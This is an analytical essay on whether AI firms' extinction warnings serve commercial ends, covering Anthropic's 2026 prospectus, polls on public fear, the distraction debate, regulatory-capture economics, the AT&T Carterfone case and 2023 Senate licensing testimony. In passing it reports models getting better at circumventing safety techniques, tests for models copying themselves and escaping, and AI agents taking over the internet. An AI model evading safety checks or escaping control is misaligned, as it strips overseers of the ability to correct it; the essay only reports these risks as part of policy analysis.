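Anthropic's sales figures fit either story. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months. That implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic withheld Mythos. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Amodei warned that AI might within a year be able to direct a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, but he gave that warning only in September, the last month of the quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes the slowdown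 to Anthropic's models doing poorly for a time compared with OpenAI's. Customers who compare products in this way may take little notice of what executives say about extinction.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus that describes its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and warned in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company acknowledged that people inside it share this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, that they did a growing share of its safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary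 risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of initial public offerings.

The length of the warnings, which impressed reporters, is weak evidence of anything. By Mills's figures, the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The section for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that nobody accuses of fear-based marketing, runs to 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can sue over an important danger that a prospectus left out, so warnings in this section serve more to protect the company from lawsuits than to promote it.

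How Anthropic described the danger in its prospectus is more informative than how much it wrote about it. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what Amodei says elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic's restraint in the prospectus is some evidence that it did not expect fear of extinction to raise its share price, although its lawyers may have required it.

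The founders' letter to shareholders is closer to a sales pitch. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reads the prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with AI risk, but in the passage it quotes, Anthropic says only that its approach differs from that of a typical company. Still, a reader who accepts both the danger and the founders' account of themselves has a reason to back them. David Hsu of the Wharton School was more critical of the offer, telling CBS News that investors are funding a race to more autonomous AI while the company concedes that capability could outpace safety.

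Anthropic also told investors that alarm could hurt it. It wrote that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could cause "public backlash" and sweeping regulation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further warning that the company's own positions on safety could bring scrutiny and disproportionate regulatory action. This warning had some basis, since the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. The dispute was about conditions of use rather than predictions of doom, but it shows that a reputation for caution can also lose a company business.

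All of these are risks to shareholders, because those are the risks the law requires companies to disclose. In this kind of prospectus, even human extinction counts as something that could adversely affect the business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second kind of prospectus.

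The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set on 10 November. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and similar claims, which was less than the $2 trillion people had discussed in early October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50, briefly lifted the company's value above $2 trillion and had slipped to about $95 by mid-afternoon. Buyers also accepted that the seven founders would keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, so investors, at least, were willing to leave Anthropic's leaders in charge.

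None of this shows that investors paid more because of the warnings. The usual way to test that is an event study, which compares a share price's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. Nobody could have run a conventional one on Anthropic before 19 November, because its shares were not publicly traded, and in October OpenAI was still only considering a listing. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their share prices depend on many other things. Even with good price data, a researcher would have trouble separating the effect of a warning from the effect of the news that comes with it. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was dangerous and unusually capable at the same time, and investors would have paid for the capability even without the warning.

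Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei repeated his warnings about misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, and promised not to bend to business or political pressure. Too many things affected the share price that day for anyone to isolate the effect of his speech. Later warnings will be easier to study, particularly those that don't accompany a new product.

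### Whether frightened people want the companies in charge

The evidence on the public is clearer, at least in the United States. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology and links to a Pew survey of June 2026. Anthropic's advisers evidently thought investors ought to know, since Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relays a CNBC report, made before the prospectus was published, that it would discuss how fearful and upset people were.

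This anxiety has not led people to trust the companies. In an earlier Pew survey, published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. More worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI (58 per cent) than that it would go too far (21 per cent). A Gallup survey from the same year found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In terms of Witte's model, much of the public accepts the threat but rejects the response that would suit the companies best.

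In the same Pew survey, however, 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so people who want outside rules don't necessarily trust the government to write them. A company could try to exploit this by arguing that officials are even less competent than it is. Totals for the whole population also don't show whether the most frightened people are the ones who distrust the companies, or whether executives' warnings frightened them in the first place. People may dislike AI because of their jobs, their electricity bills or fake pictures. Still, the polls make it hard to believe that fear has won the companies a popular mandate, and Altman's complaint about AI's image in August 2026 suggests that he recognised this.

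Public opinion doesn't settle who controls the technology, because a company can keep control without being liked if no one else takes it. In late 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Amodei said in the same report that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. His discomfort may be real, but he was still one of those people. If companies do use fear to keep control, that fear has to influence the few hundred officials and legislators who could change who has it, and surveys of ordinary adults don't measure its effect on them.

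### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The distraction charge is also about attention. Academics who make it include the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor. Within days of the pause letter's appearance in March 2023, Bender and three colleagues who had written a well-known paper with her on the dangers of language models replied that AI was already causing harm, that the harm came from companies' choices, and that regulators should hold the companies accountable. A few months later, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to that editorial, asks why anyone should have to choose between present and future risks.

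Some people who make this argument have business reasons to favor it. Nick Clegg said that current problems deserved our full attention when he was a senior executive at Meta, which was then giving away models that people worried about catastrophe wanted to restrict. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has also called the developers' fears a distraction. We can't judge whether Bender and Vallor are right from either man's business interests.

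In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants in general were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

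This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. It also shows that alarming headlines do alarm people, which the polls could not establish. But a participant can say she is very worried about every item on a list, while a legislature has limited time to deal with them. The experiments also measured answers given soon after a few headlines, and years of speeches and hearings might have different effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

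Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, take on that larger version by writing the argument out. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they recommend regulating themselves.
3. It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
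4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from addressing present harms if it has these effects. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have produced both the investment and the worry. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who became prominent through wealth and usually played risks down. AI companies also talk about present harms, including ones that embarrass them. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company took the feature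 offline. On policy, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the evidence largely fails to support the charge.

The paper is convincing on causes and less so on legislation. Newsom's veto shows that a bill about catastrophe failed, but California's legislators had already spent much of a session on it, and the charge concerns how they spend their time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though not because he was worried about extinction. The paper also relies on signs that interest in AI's present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction was rising. But interest in everything to do with AI grew in those years, and attention to surveillance or low pay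 might have grown faster still if newspapers and committees had heard less about extinction. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group isn't neutral, but the paper lays out its reasoning step by step, which lets critics challenge it.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator who mainly fears biased decisions might make developers clean their training data, which could be useless against a system that pursues its own goals. Other rules address both kinds of risk. For example, a duty to report accidents can cover both a wrongful arrest and an escaped model. To settle the matter, someone would have to count hearings, staff, budgets and enforcement cases over several years, and compare places where politicians talked a lot about extinction with places where they did not.

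## How warnings could keep competitors out

Unlike the distraction charge, which is about the laws that legislators neglect while they discuss extinction, the competitor charge is about the laws they pass. The large companies would have to obey the same rules as their smaller competitors, but economists have been explaining since the 1970s why a company might want a rule that costs it money.

### Why an industry might seek regulation

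In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself and the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many people had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly or pollution.

Stigler's argument depends on companies having more reason than their customers to pay attention to regulation. A rule that slightly raises prices may cost each customer a few dollars a year, too little to justify studying the rule, let alone campaigning against it. The same rule may bring each company in the industry millions, so the companies hire lobbyists and attend hearings. One favour an industry can ask for is control over new entrants. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not let in a single new major carrier since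 its creation in 1938.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now associate it with him. He also accepted that governments sometimes impose regulation on an industry that doesn't want it. Later scholars have been more cautious. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls his core argument compelling but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Another ProMarket essay lists five core weaknesses in his article, starting with overclaiming.

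*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. Groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry could all lose business to AI, so each has a reason to stress the dangers of using AI in its own field.

### Gaining from a rule that raises your own costs

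*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a company can harm a competitor. The company can sell below cost until the competitor fails, but it may never recover the money it loses. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. This can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because a company with higher costs tends to sell less and charge more.

Suppose a large company and a small one both charge $10 for the same amount of AI use. A new rule adds $1 to the large company's cost per sale and $3 to the small one's. If the small company passes on the whole increase, it charges $13. The large company can then charge $12, still undercut its competitor and earn $1 more per sale than before, even after its added cost. Its total profits rise as long as customers don't cut back too much.

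Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea of raising competitors' costs to a 1968 paper on wages, which drew on a case against an American mining company. A mine with modern machinery needs fewer workers per tonne, so a pay rise across the industry harms it less than it harms competitors with older machinery. Companies can also raise competitors' costs without help from a government. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly made contracts with electricity companies in which they agreed to withhold power from its competitors. Alcoa did not buy electricity under these contracts.

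A company that uses warnings to harm a competitor does not necessarily profit from it. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), Krattenmaker and Salop proposed asking whether the competitors' disadvantage is large enough to let the favoured company raise its price. If four large AI developers compete fiercely with one another, driving out a dozen start-ups may not let any of the four charge more, but driving out a free open-weight model of similar quality might.

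### A $5 million rule

The cost of complying with a safety rule is often largely fixed, meaning it changes little with the number of customers a company serves. Suppose a rule required every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, documents and lawyers. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the rule covers every developer and then if it exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

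| Annual revenue | Everyone complies | Companies below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without the exemption, the rule would probably put the smallest company out of business and barely affect the largest. The exemption means the smallest company pays nothing, but it leaves the company at the threshold worst off. That company, which may be the largest company's most serious competitor, has to spend a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on the rule as the largest does. The threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to stay small, because growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would add $2 million in revenue and $5 million in costs. Legislators can reduce this effect by phasing in the requirements.

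Unlike the extra $3 per sale in the earlier example, a fixed cost doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so a small company that can afford it has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The large company gains only if the small one closes, never starts, or diverts money from improving its product to compliance.

Revenue may also be a poor measure of what a company can afford. A laboratory with no sales and $1 billion from investors would be exempt, although $5 million is only half a per cent of its money. A rule may also cost the giant more in lost sales than in compliance. A one-week delay to a product that brings in a tenth of its revenue could cost it about $96 million in sales. A large company may therefore welcome paperwork but oppose any rule that lets a regulator delay a launch.

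### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule because it would hurt competitors needs to give legislators a reason they can repeat in public, and a warning of danger can supply one. The economist Bruce Yandle, who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how this happens without deception. His example was Sunday bans on alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

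The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money and a strong interest in keeping it. The two groups didn't have to meet, and the bootleggers didn't have to say anything about morality. The Baptists were sincere, but Yandle's account doesn't depend on whether they were right about drink.

In AI, the Baptist might be a researcher who calls for licences because they believe a future model could kill millions of people. The bootlegger might be a company whose large legal department makes licences easy to get. A single company can play both parts if its safety staff want a rule because they are frightened and its sales staff see that the rule will hurt a competitor.

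A law's details show whose interests it serves more clearly than its purpose does. Bans on Sunday liquor sales helped bootleggers, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined their best day if the police had enforced it. People who fear AI may be so relieved to get a law that they pay little attention to its exemptions and reporting forms, which a company's lawyers study closely.

A rule can also protect the public and large companies at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks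 to leave the market. Few people would end drug testing requirements just because they favor established firms.

### Which rules burden whom

A licensing requirement stops a company from operating until an official approves it. The delay can cost the company more than the application. A large developer can sell its existing models while it waits, whereas a start-up with one unfinished model may run out of money. Newcomers therefore bear most of the burden, particularly if the law lets companies already in the market carry on as before. But a strict licensing body could also refuse a large developer's next model, and that developer would then be the main loser.

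A compute threshold limits a rule to models whose training took more than a set amount of calculation, which legislators use as a rough measure of capability. At first the rule burdens only the richest developers, so it would do little for a company that wanted to crush start-ups. As chips become cheaper, however, smaller companies will be able to afford the same amount of calculation, and the rule will eventually cover them too unless someone raises the threshold. Better training methods, by contrast, can produce dangerous models that the rule doesn't cover, because training them takes less calculation.

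Mandatory audits resemble the $5 million rule because testing a model takes about the same work whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so small developers pay more per customer. They may also have to wait if there are few qualified auditors and the large companies have already booked them. And if the law copies the tests that one developer already runs, that developer has almost nothing new to do.

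Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It requires less paperwork, and a company with few users normally faces less risk from it. Very large claims fall hardest on companies that can pay them, because a start-up that causes a billion dollars of damage can go bankrupt and leave most of the bill unpaid, so it has less reason to be careful. Legislators can require insurance, but then the start-up has to find an insurer, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

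Limits on open weights burden the companies that give models away, as well as the universities and small businesses that build on them. A rule can have this effect without mentioning open weights. If a law required every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model, a closed developer could comply, but an open-weight developer could not shut down copies that others had downloaded. Anyone who seriously fears misuse would want developers to have that power, so the harm to competitors does not prove that the law's supporters intended it.

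### AT&T and the devices it called dangerous

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and made the telephones, which customers had to rent. Its terms of service banned customers from attaching anything AT&T had not supplied. The company said outside devices could damage the network, injure its workers and spoil service for other people. The ban also protected its equipment business.

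The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped on to a telephone's mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear the caller. It had no electrical parts. AT&T told customers they were not allowed to use it, and in 1948 the small company that made it complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator. Acoustics experts testified for the company, but the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, ruling that the cup harmed the telephone service by muffling the caller's voice.

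A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956. The judges noted that callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and nobody proposed to ban that. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". A general fear about outside devices could not justify banning this one without evidence that it harmed the network. AT&T then rewrote its terms to allow devices like the Hush-A-Phone and kept the ban on most others.

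Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, brought the next important challenge. His Carterfone connected two-way radios to the telephone system, so someone on the telephone could talk to a person in a vehicle or on a remote oil field. The user put the handset in a cradle, which passed the sound to and from the radio without an electrical connection to the telephone line. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers that using one broke its rules. He sued, and the court asked the FCC to decide whether the ban was lawful.

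AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and therefore had to control everything connected to it. In 1968 the FCC rejected this argument. It found that the Carterfone met a need and did not harm the system, and that AT&T had not shown why protecting the network required a ban on harmless devices. AT&T could still exclude devices that did cause harm and propose technical standards for the rest.

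AT&T responded by requiring customers to put a protective device, which it supplied for a fee, between outside equipment and the line. In 1970 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that uncontrolled connections could harm the network and the people working on it, for instance through dangerous voltages. But it also concluded that a programme of standards and certification could prevent this harm just as well as AT&T's device. The FCC set up such a programme in 1975. After further court battles, any manufacturer could sell a telephone, answering machine or modem that met the standards.

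AT&T had therefore identified a real threat but proposed the wrong remedy, and establishing this took almost thirty years. The delay protected AT&T from competition, whether or not its executives believed their warnings. An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FCC. Engineers could attach a device to a telephone line and measure what happened, and most of the possible damage was repairable. A test of an AI model may miss an ability that appears later, and a regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the fear was justified.

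### What researchers have found about AI

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that public fear helps technology companies advance their interests, including their own authority over regulation. They add that these companies' executives also ask for subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight. If so, those measures would lower the companies' own costs, which is a different benefit from raising a competitor's.

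Experts who follow AI policy closely have worried more about weak rules than about excessive ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, neither an unpopular rule nor failed lobbying counts as capture. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other non-profits. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

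Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That argument no longer holds, given Anthropic's sales in 2026. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about start-ups that want to build frontier models, since $5 million would add only half a per cent to that cost, but it doesn't apply to companies that adapt existing models for much less.

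A former congressional staff member said that a large company can gain a subtler advantage by asking legislators to turn its existing practices into law. The company then has little more to spend, while its competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee thought that some companies genuinely support regulation but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their position. This view is close to Yandle's account.

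In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, meaning that they steer which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and selective release or withholding of information in 9. The status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in 7. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Because there were so few interviews, some of them arranged through personal contacts, these numbers are a guide to what experts worried about but don't measure how often companies use each method.

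One interviewee gave the example of moving requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a similar choice with a mathematical model in which a developer creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety standards that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standards at all, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. A weak rule for specialists alone would spare the large developer and burden its smaller customers without protecting the public.

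Companies may also use their safety work to argue for weaker rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how this could happen with safety tests, the release of open models and methods for training AI to behave as its developers intend. They find that developers call the tests rigorous enough to reveal when a model becomes dangerous, and therefore a sound basis for voluntary promises, yet describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. Together, these claims support leaving the tests in the companies' hands. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which had an incentive to give good ratings because they were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

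They do not claim that the safety methods fail, and the immaturity of the science can be a genuine reason not to write today's tests into law. Their evidence consists of examples and company documents, so it shows how safety work could weaken regulation but not how often it has. It also gives little support to the charge that companies use warnings to keep competitors out, because a company that uses safety to keep rules voluntary gives up the chance to use compulsory rules against its competitors.

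Resistance to regulation was likewise more common than demand for it in the largest count of industry tactics. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 tactics, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection made by experts in the researchers' own circle. The other 75 were Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

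They recorded 249 instances of the tactics. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that companies or officials used to justify the tactics, and sorted these arguments into 11 groups. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Others appealed to the national interest or economic competitiveness. None of the 11 groups consisted of warnings that AI itself is dangerous, even though the readers could record any argument they noticed and one of the summits was about AI safety.

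This is evidence against the idea that alarm was the industry's main argument in those years, but the counts are rough. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also made a large difference, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition of capture is also much wider than Stigler's, since it covers companies that simply break the law. Newspapers also can't report what a company tells officials in private unless someone leaks it.

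### "Regulatory capture" as an argument against regulation

Companies that want fewer rules also accuse others of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, particularly when they serve the accuser's interests. Their examples include statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away. Such an accusation lets a company oppose a rule in the name of small businesses and the public. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a wider campaign to present AI regulation as unnecessary bureaucracy that holds back progress.

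Yandle's account fits these opponents of regulation just as well. Academics who value open research can be the Baptists, and companies that profit from unregulated models can be the bootleggers.

People with no product to sell make the argument too. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article by a law professor, describes a recurring pattern in which a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches the companies already in the market. Dickinson would rely mainly on existing law, such as the right to sue for harm, and let judges apply it case by case. He also objects to new legislation because he thinks legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it.

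Stigler's theory is a reason for legislators to examine a proposal closely, but not a reason to reject every rule. It applies equally to a company that lobbies against having any rule. Leaving the market alone also doesn't guarantee that newcomers can enter it, since the price of computing already excludes most of them from the frontier. If a critic's real concern is the burden on small companies, exempting those companies should resolve much of it. A critic who opposes the rule just as strongly after legislators add the exemption probably has another objection and should state it.

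### How to tell an entry barrier from a safety rule

The telephone case suggests checking whether a rule's requirements depend on the danger, as they should if the rule is mainly about safety. A law against using AI to make poison should apply only to models that could help with it, whoever owns them. An exemption for companies already in the market would be suspicious unless their models were safer.

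It also matters whether another rule would have given similar protection while letting more companies compete. The FCC's certification programme was such a rule, but AT&T preferred its own device. Legislators can test a company's motives by offering to remove the advantage, for example by paying for small developers' audits or giving those developers more time to comply. A company worried about danger might accept if the protection stayed the same. One that wanted to weaken its competitors would probably resist, though it might also honestly fear careless start-ups. Draft amendments and private letters to officials are better evidence of a company's motives than speeches, because they show which details it tried to change.

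The company's position on rules that would hurt it is also evidence of its motives. If it supports letting a regulator delay the company's next model, it is accepting a cost that could be far larger than any compliance bill. If it supports reporting duties but opposes the power to delay, the charge that it wants to keep competitors out becomes more plausible, although it may simply doubt that the regulator would use that power well.

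Once a rule is in force, researchers can compare places that have it with similar places that don't. They should look at how many companies enter and leave the market, what customers pay and how many accidents happen. An entry barrier should leave fewer competitors and higher prices than there would otherwise have been, without much gain in safety. The comparison will be difficult in AI, where prices change quickly and the worst accidents are rare. The figures also won't include companies that were never founded because of the rule or catastrophes that it prevented.

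## What the companies have asked governments to do

Between 2023 and 2026, frontier developers asked governments to license AI models, and later asked them not to. They also asked governments to let states make their own laws, and later to override those laws. Their warnings changed much less. The requests are a fairly direct test of the charges that companies use alarm to keep competitors out and that they want to keep control of their models. To keep competitors out, a company would have to ask for a rule that does so, and to keep control of its models, it would have to resist outside bodies that could take it away.

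### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. He also asked for independent audits and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted the senators to regulate risky uses of AI instead and saw no need for a new agency.

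Critics who say the companies want to hold back competitors would expect them to ask for a licence requirement. But the agency could also have refused OpenAI a licence, which makes the request odd if the company's main aim was to keep control. Altman said he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote later that month that developers below a high capability threshold should not need licences or audits. This exemption would have protected start-ups until their models reached the threshold.

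Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Most of the duties would then have fallen on those users. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had objected to, but added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. In May 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

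OpenAI could honestly hold both positions, because GPT-3 had none of the abilities that Altman wanted to license. The combination also suited the company, because the strictest rules would have applied to future models, and OpenAI could have kept selling its existing ones with few new duties.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out the licensing idea in more detail that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report frontier projects, and either a supervisor who could punish violations or a licensing system. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm, including four with OpenAI and two with Google DeepMind, though they were not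 writing on their employers' behalf.

They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and they warned that the industry might capture the regulator. Some of their suggestions would have been costly for the companies, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations and assessing a model's risks before training it. They proposed using the amount of training computation as a first way to identify frontier models, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law.

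### The charges by Ng and LeCun

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain and later DeepLearning.AI, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore creating fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used as a weapon. He thought a licensing law would crush innovation. Days later, Yann LeCun of Meta wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if their campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

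Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that governments needed to start discussing the risks of very capable systems early. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy.

Hinton's reply is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it doesn't address how their lobbyists used it. Ng had a real example of that in Altman's proposal for a licence. LeCun's accusation was too broad, because the three men he accused had asked for different things. Amodei had told the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could help people misuse biology on a large scale, and had asked for a secure supply chain, a system of testing and audits, and more funding for research on measuring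 AI's abilities. Audits can burden small firms too, but they don't require a company to get permission before it starts work.

### Who spoke to Congress

Altman and Amodei appeared in a series of six hearings held in 2023 and 2024, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach (2026) analysed the series in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that participants used stories about AI's past and future to support particular kinds of regulation and to make the alternatives look infeasible or even anti-American.

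This supports the complaint that companies had unusual access to legislators. It doesn't show that they all used that access to spread alarm. Nor does it show that discussion of extinction displaced other subjects, since two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. An industry background also doesn't reliably indicate what a witness wanted. The final hearing included Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman when she was on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had resigned from the company over safety.

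The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023. Congress did not create it.

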